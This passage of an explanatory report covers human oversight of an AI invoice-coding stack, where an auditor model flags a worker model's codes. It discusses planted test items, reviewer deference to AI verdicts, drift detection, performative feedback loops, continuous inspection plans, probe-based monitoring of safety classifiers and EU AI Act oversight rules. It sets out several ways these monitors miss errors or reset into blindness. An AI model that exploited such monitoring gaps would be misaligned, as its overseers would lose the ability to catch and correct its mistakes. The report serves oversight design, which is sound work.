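Planting can also increase false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two ways of using the same amount of work. In one, two people checked every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person checked each image, and planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. When the targets were blurry discs that resembled tumours, planting helped people find more of them, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The participants were mostly students, but the difference between clear letters and blurry discs may carry over to auditing, where a wrong vendor number is clear and a receipt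 can be ambiguous.

A learning stack would train on those false alarms. If 1% of codes were wrong, and planting cut a reviewer's misses from 20% to 10% but raised the share of correct codes they changed from 2% to 6%, mistaken corrections would rise from 71% to 87% of all corrections. Second confirmation would then be even more important.

The firm can also use planted invoices to measure reviewers. If a reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted errors, the true miss rate is probably between 13% and 29%. The firm also needs to plant correct invoices to measure how often reviewers wrongly change them. That takes more invoices, because even with 500 invoices, 10 mistakes are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 3.6%. The firm has to leave all planted invoices out of its error counts.

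### Blind review, second reviewers and more time

The firm can hide the auditor's verdict until the reviewer has chosen a code. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* made their own judgments before they saw the model's. Comparing the two then helped them find labels they had missed, such as "vegetarian" for someone who commented in Italian that a dish didn't look vegetarian. But judging first doesn't guarantee independence. The participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues also gave estimates before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still grew more confident in its mistakes. The firm should therefore record the first judgment and send any later change to a second person.

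Hiding the verdict doesn't achieve much if reviewers know that every invoice on their list has been flagged. Mixing in the random audits without marking them solves this and requires no extra reviews. Errors are also more common in the combined list than among the random audits alone, so reviewers should miss fewer of them, though they may make more false corrections.

A firm can measure how much its reviewers defer to the auditor by copying the design of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). Some annotators in that study labelled texts without help, while others saw a language model's suggestions, which were either plain, marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted as labels. If invoice reviewers who see the auditor's verdict agree with it much more often than those who don't, the firm can check both groups' accuracy on invoices whose correct codes it already knows.

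Having a second person check *everything*, rather than only confirm corrections, doubles the work and is meant to catch misses. The evidence that it does so is mixed. *Errors in visual search* suggests one reason. People seem to miss clearly visible targets at random, so a second person has a good chance of finding them, but they tend to miss faint targets repeatedly. A second reviewer may notice a mistyped account number but will probably also accept the groceries.

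Giving people more time per item also has a poor record. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those also increased false alarms. People may miss some targets because their attention drifts, which slowing them down doesn't prevent. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to this, based on an experiment with 60 people.

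Gooen's Samantha has a better chance of being right when she spends 40 hours on a paper instead of 4, because she can use the extra time to obtain new evidence, for instance by repeating an analysis. Similarly, an invoice reviewer can't learn who ate the food by studying a supermarket receipt for an hour, but could find out by calling the director for two minutes.

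## How can drift be noticed and stopped?

Even perfect reviewers see only a small share of the invoices, and the auditor chooses most of the ones they see. If the task or the models change, reviewers may be checking the wrong invoices. The easiest way to look for drift is to watch the auditor's output, such as the number of invoices it flags each week. The table below shows how five changes might affect that number. The figures are invented and leave out random audits.

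| What changes | Invoices flagged | Wrong codes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8,000 | 800 |
| New suppliers send 5,000 of the invoices | 9,100 | 860 |
| A worker update halves the errors, but the auditor misses half of the rest | 5,900 | 1,000 |
| An auditor update raises its miss rate to 50% | 6,800 | 2,000 |
| A new accounting rule affects 1,000 invoices | 8,000 | 1,750 |
| Suppliers reword 500 invoices that the auditor used to flag | 7,500 | 1,300 |

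Only the new suppliers cause more flags, and they do the least damage. The auditor doesn't recognise their layouts or vendor codes, so its confidence is often low and it escalates. In three other cases, there are fewer flags while more wrong codes reach the books.

The accounting rule does not affect the auditor's scores. After the April decision to put late fees in a separate account, the invoices look the same as in March, the worker proposes the same codes and the auditor gives them the same scores, even though the correct code for late fees has changed.

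Suppliers might adapt because flagged invoices take longer to pay. If a supplier notices that invoices labelled "site maintenance" get paid faster than those labelled "equipment and installation", it may start describing new machines as maintenance. The worker then codes them as repairs, and the auditor passes them.

The firm needs a different check for each of these changes. To test updates, it can keep a fixed set of invoices with confirmed codes, exclude them from training and run every new worker and auditor on them before release. Since the invoices stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the models. Whoever changed the accounting rule in the finance department can tell the team, which can then update the test set and have people check late fees directly.

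Random audits can reveal all five changes, but slowly. After the new rule, reviewers auditing 920 passed invoices in a week would find about 17 wrong codes instead of 8, which is hard to miss. After the suppliers' rewording, they would find about 13, which could still be chance. The audits also have to be recent, because old ones don't show the current risk, and reviewers have to know the new rule and apply it consistently.

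### When the auditor changes its own future data

When suppliers adapt, this is an example of what *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a performative effect, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response to such shifts is to keep retraining on new data, and the paper shows when this leads to a stable model.

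Suppose the auditor estimates each month what share of "maintenance" invoices are really for equipment. The higher its estimate, the more "maintenance" invoices it escalates and the fewer suppliers mislabel equipment this way. Let the true share be 30% − *k* × the estimate (but never below zero), where *k* measures how strongly suppliers react. The auditor starts with an estimate of zero, then uses each month's true share as its next estimate.

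| Month | True share if *k* = 0.5 | True share if *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 15% | 0% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 30% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 20.6% | 30% |
| Many | 20% | Keeps alternating |

With the weaker reaction, the distance from 20% halves every month, but with the stronger one, the auditor is always a month behind. It becomes less strict when suppliers behave well, and they then start misbehaving again.

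In general, let θ stand for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. Each round of retraining picks the model that has the lowest average loss on the data produced by the previous model:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so when γ is large, one model fits the data clearly better than its neighbours. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If the auditor minimises squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is *k*, so the condition is *k* < 1.

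The condition is hard to verify because the firm doesn't know how strongly its suppliers react. With a limited sample in each round, the guarantee requires ε to be less than half of γ/β, and even then the model only gets close to the stable point. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which would no longer hold if an accounting rule changed. A neural network's loss also usually lacks the required curvature. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore reformulates the problem so the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

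A firm can't conclude from steady results that its stack is working well, because a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. When *k* = 0.5, the auditor settles on an estimate of 20%, which is exactly right. But if it kept its estimate fixed at 27.5%, the higher estimate would push the true share down to about 16%, and its average squared error would also be slightly lower (0.149 instead of 0.160). *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, and in one example retraining converges to the worst possible model even though ε is below γ/β.

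Smaller updates can help. If the auditor in the example moved its estimate only halfway towards the latest share each month, the swings at *k* = 1.2 would die out and the share would settle at about 13.6%, although the theorem on gradual updates doesn't guarantee this in general. To find out whether suppliers are reacting to the auditor, the firm could keep the old auditor for a randomly chosen half of them. A new tax rule would affect both halves, while adaptation to the new auditor should appear only in the half that the new auditor reviews.

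### Checking more as soon as an error turns up

Factories needed a way to adjust the amount of inspection long before they had learning machines. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, proposed a plan for goods that come off a production line one by one. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

1. Check every item until *i* in a row are good.
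2. Then check only a random fraction *f*. At the first defect, go back to step 1.

If a share *p* of the items is defective, the average share that inspectors check is

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*).

The term (1 − *p*)^*i* is the chance that *i* items in a row are good. When defects are rare, inspectors soon get through step 1 and spend most of their time sampling. With *f* = 5% and *i* = 100, and with every defect they find replaced by a good item, the plan gives these results:

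| Defect rate | Average share checked | Defects that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% |
| 2% | 28.4% | 1.43% |
| 4% | 75.7% | 0.97% |
| 10% | More than 99.9% | 0.005% |

The share of defects that remain never exceeds about 1.5%, because a worse process triggers more checking. Suppose an invoice firm applied the plan to the invoices its auditor passes, with *i* = 100 and *f* = 1%, the same rate as its random audits. In a normal week, reviewers would check about 2,200 of the 92,000 passed invoices. After the change to late fees, they would check about 5,900, without anyone having to notice the change first.

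But Dodge's calculation assumes that every item has the same chance of being defective and that items are independent of each other. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the remaining defects without this assumption, though at a different level. According to Hryniewicz, the limit becomes

(1/*f* − 1) / (*i* + 1/*f*),

which is 15.8% for *f* = 5% and *i* = 100, ten times as high as before. To reach it, an all-knowing "evil demon" would have to run the production line. It would make 100 good items while inspectors checked everything, then only defective ones until they caught one. On average they would catch the 20th, so 19 of every 120 items would be defective and get through.

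A learning stack also breaks Dodge's assumptions, though less severely than the demon, which no invoice firm faces. Errors tend to cluster by supplier, and each retraining changes the error rate. If suppliers sent doubtful invoices when checking was light, the result would move towards the demon's 15.8%.

Reviewers' mistakes also affect how many invoices get checked. Each time reviewers wrongly "correct" a right code, they go back to full checking. If they did this to 2% of right codes, they would check 28% of the invoices even if every code were right. When they miss an error, they keep sampling when they should have gone back to full checking. The firm should have a second person confirm an error before it returns to full checking.

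Hryniewicz considers the return to full checking after a single defect the plan's weakest point, because constant changes in workload are hard to organise. Dodge and a colleague later proposed a version that returns to full checking only if a second defect is found within a set number of items after the first. This version reacts too slowly when quality suddenly drops, so another also checks the four items right after the first defect. Other statisticians added more sampling levels, so that the sampling rate keeps falling during a long run of good results.

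### From an alarm to a repair

A drift alarm helps only if the firm can then afford the labels needed to repair its models. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested such a repair on classifiers that label chatbot exchanges as safe or unsafe. They added probes that estimate, from a classifier's internal activity, how likely its verdict is to be wrong under the operator's written policy. One probe checks "safe" verdicts for missed violations, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts for needless blocks. If a verdict is probably wrong, the system reverses it.

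The same estimates can also signal drift without any labels. A monitor counts the verdicts that the probes flag as doubtful and adds up the excess over the normal rate. When the total crosses a threshold, the operator gets labels for 300 recent exchanges and retrains the probes. The operator then tests the repair on a separate set of 300 labeled exchanges. It passes if, compared with before the drift, the share of violations caught has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and the share of harmless exchanges blocked has risen by no more than 5. If it fails, the operator can add training labels 300 at a time, up to a total of 1,200, before having to retrain the classifier itself.

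Sandoval and Topcu simulated drift by mixing in a kind of harmful content that the probes hadn't been trained on, such as fraud or disinformation. Its share rose steadily from zero to as much as 30%. They did ten runs for each of ten kinds of content, for a total of 100 episodes.

In a separate test, the alarm went off in all 100 runs with drift, typically when the new content had reached 11.5% of the traffic. By then, about 420 exchanges of the new kind had arrived. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A simpler monitor that used only the classifier's own scores also detected the drift in all 100 runs, slightly later (at 13.4%) but with no false alarms, so the probes were not essential for noticing this kind of drift.

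| Outcome of the repair | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Passed after the first 300 training labels | 64 |
| Passed after 600 to 1,200 | 15 |
| Did not pass within the budget | 21 |

The median number of labels needed was 600, including those for the test. For the invoice firm, this would add about 7% to one week's 8,920 checks. When Sandoval and Topcu repeated the episodes with as many labels as their data could supply, 87 passed. The other 13 failed with every number of labels tried, up to 3,720, and more labels made little difference for most of them.

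Repair succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, but only 44 of the 79 repaired systems caught a larger share of violations than before, while 27 caught the same share and 8 caught a smaller one. Passing the test often required little or no improvement. The test is also imprecise, because with 300 labels the measured share of violations caught has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the 5-point tolerance.

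After one of the 13 failures, Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier on 480 labels from that episode. With a refreshed probe, both the retrained classifier and the old one passed on a larger test set. The original failure had come from the small test, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining was necessary.

The labels came from GPT-5-Nano, a language model whose labels matched human labels on 93% of this dataset. The study therefore doesn't show how well the repair works with people's corrections or with drift that arises naturally.

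The most worrying result came from five sequences in which one kind of new content followed another on the same system. After each repair, the monitor used the recent mix of content as its new baseline. Three sequences ended with a failed repair. The other two ended when a new kind of content set off no alarm. By then, earlier kinds made up 43% and 54% of the baseline traffic. Nobody collected labels without an alarm, so nobody knows how much harm got through. An invoice firm that resets its alarm after each repair should also compare current traffic with its original baseline, and continue random audits when no alarm goes off.

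Such a monitor also can't detect the new rule on late fees. Unchanged invoices produce the same internal activity and therefore the same estimates.

### When the measurement itself is wrong

A sudden rise in errors may also come from a faulty rule for counting them. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) audited how they evaluate SharpInsight, their team's Chinese-language business-analysis agent. One rule searched for the word 人工 ("human"), but 87% of its hits were part of 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). After they changed its search phrases and added a list of exceptions, the rule had no hits in the whole log.

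They made seven such corrections. To save money, the evaluation had shown its AI judges only the beginning and end of long answers, a median of about 6% of the text for long reports. When the judges read 20 of these reports in full, the average quality score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share without contradictions fell from 90% to 5%. The reports hadn't changed, but a firm that switched to full texts without testing both methods on the same reports might have blamed the latest model update for the drop.

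Return visits were another misleading measure. Users came back within a week more often after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), partly because they had to repeat the request. When Ren and Ahn excluded repeated requests, the rates were 47.5% after a failure and 55.7% after a success, with overlapping margins of error.

They also measured how often comparing two versions would raise a false alarm. They split the same users into two random halves 4,000 times, so any apparent difference had to be due to chance. A standard test that treated each exchange as independent found at least one difference in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users can shift an average. When they grouped exchanges by user and adjusted the thresholds, the false alarm rate fell to 4.5%. But the stricter test could reliably detect only large declines in quality, such as a rise in failed answers from 3.6%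 to 6.8%. An invoice firm that groups its invoices by supplier would probably face the same trade-off.

A rule that works for one group of users can also work less well for another. One rule detected users who had to repeat a request. On SharpInsight, 94% of its hits were right and it found 46% of the cases. On public conversations with a different assistant, these figures fell to 75% and 21%. The firm should therefore retest its counting rules whenever it takes on a new kind of client.

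Ren and Ahn took most of their reference answers from two Claude models, which may make the same mistakes, and they say the next step is a set of human-checked answers. They had not yet deployed the resulting fixes to the agent, so the study shows that an audit can find faulty measurements but not that the agent improved.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make part of this work compulsory for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state how accurate they are and by which measure. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A worker that retrains on codes its auditor wrongly passed is an example. Where appropriate,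 developers must also guard against people who manipulate the training data.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The system's design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A reviewer who sees only what the auditor flags could hardly meet the monitoring requirement for errors the auditor misses.

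Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

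The law firm Paul, Weiss gives recruitment and credit scoring as examples of the first type, and medical devices and vehicles as examples of the second. It doesn't list invoice coding, so the company in the running example would probably not have to comply, though a company using a similar stack to screen job applicants would.

Article 15 does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of human checks. Technical standards are meant to fill in such details, and their delay was one reason for the postponement. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the new dates apply whether or not the rest are ready.
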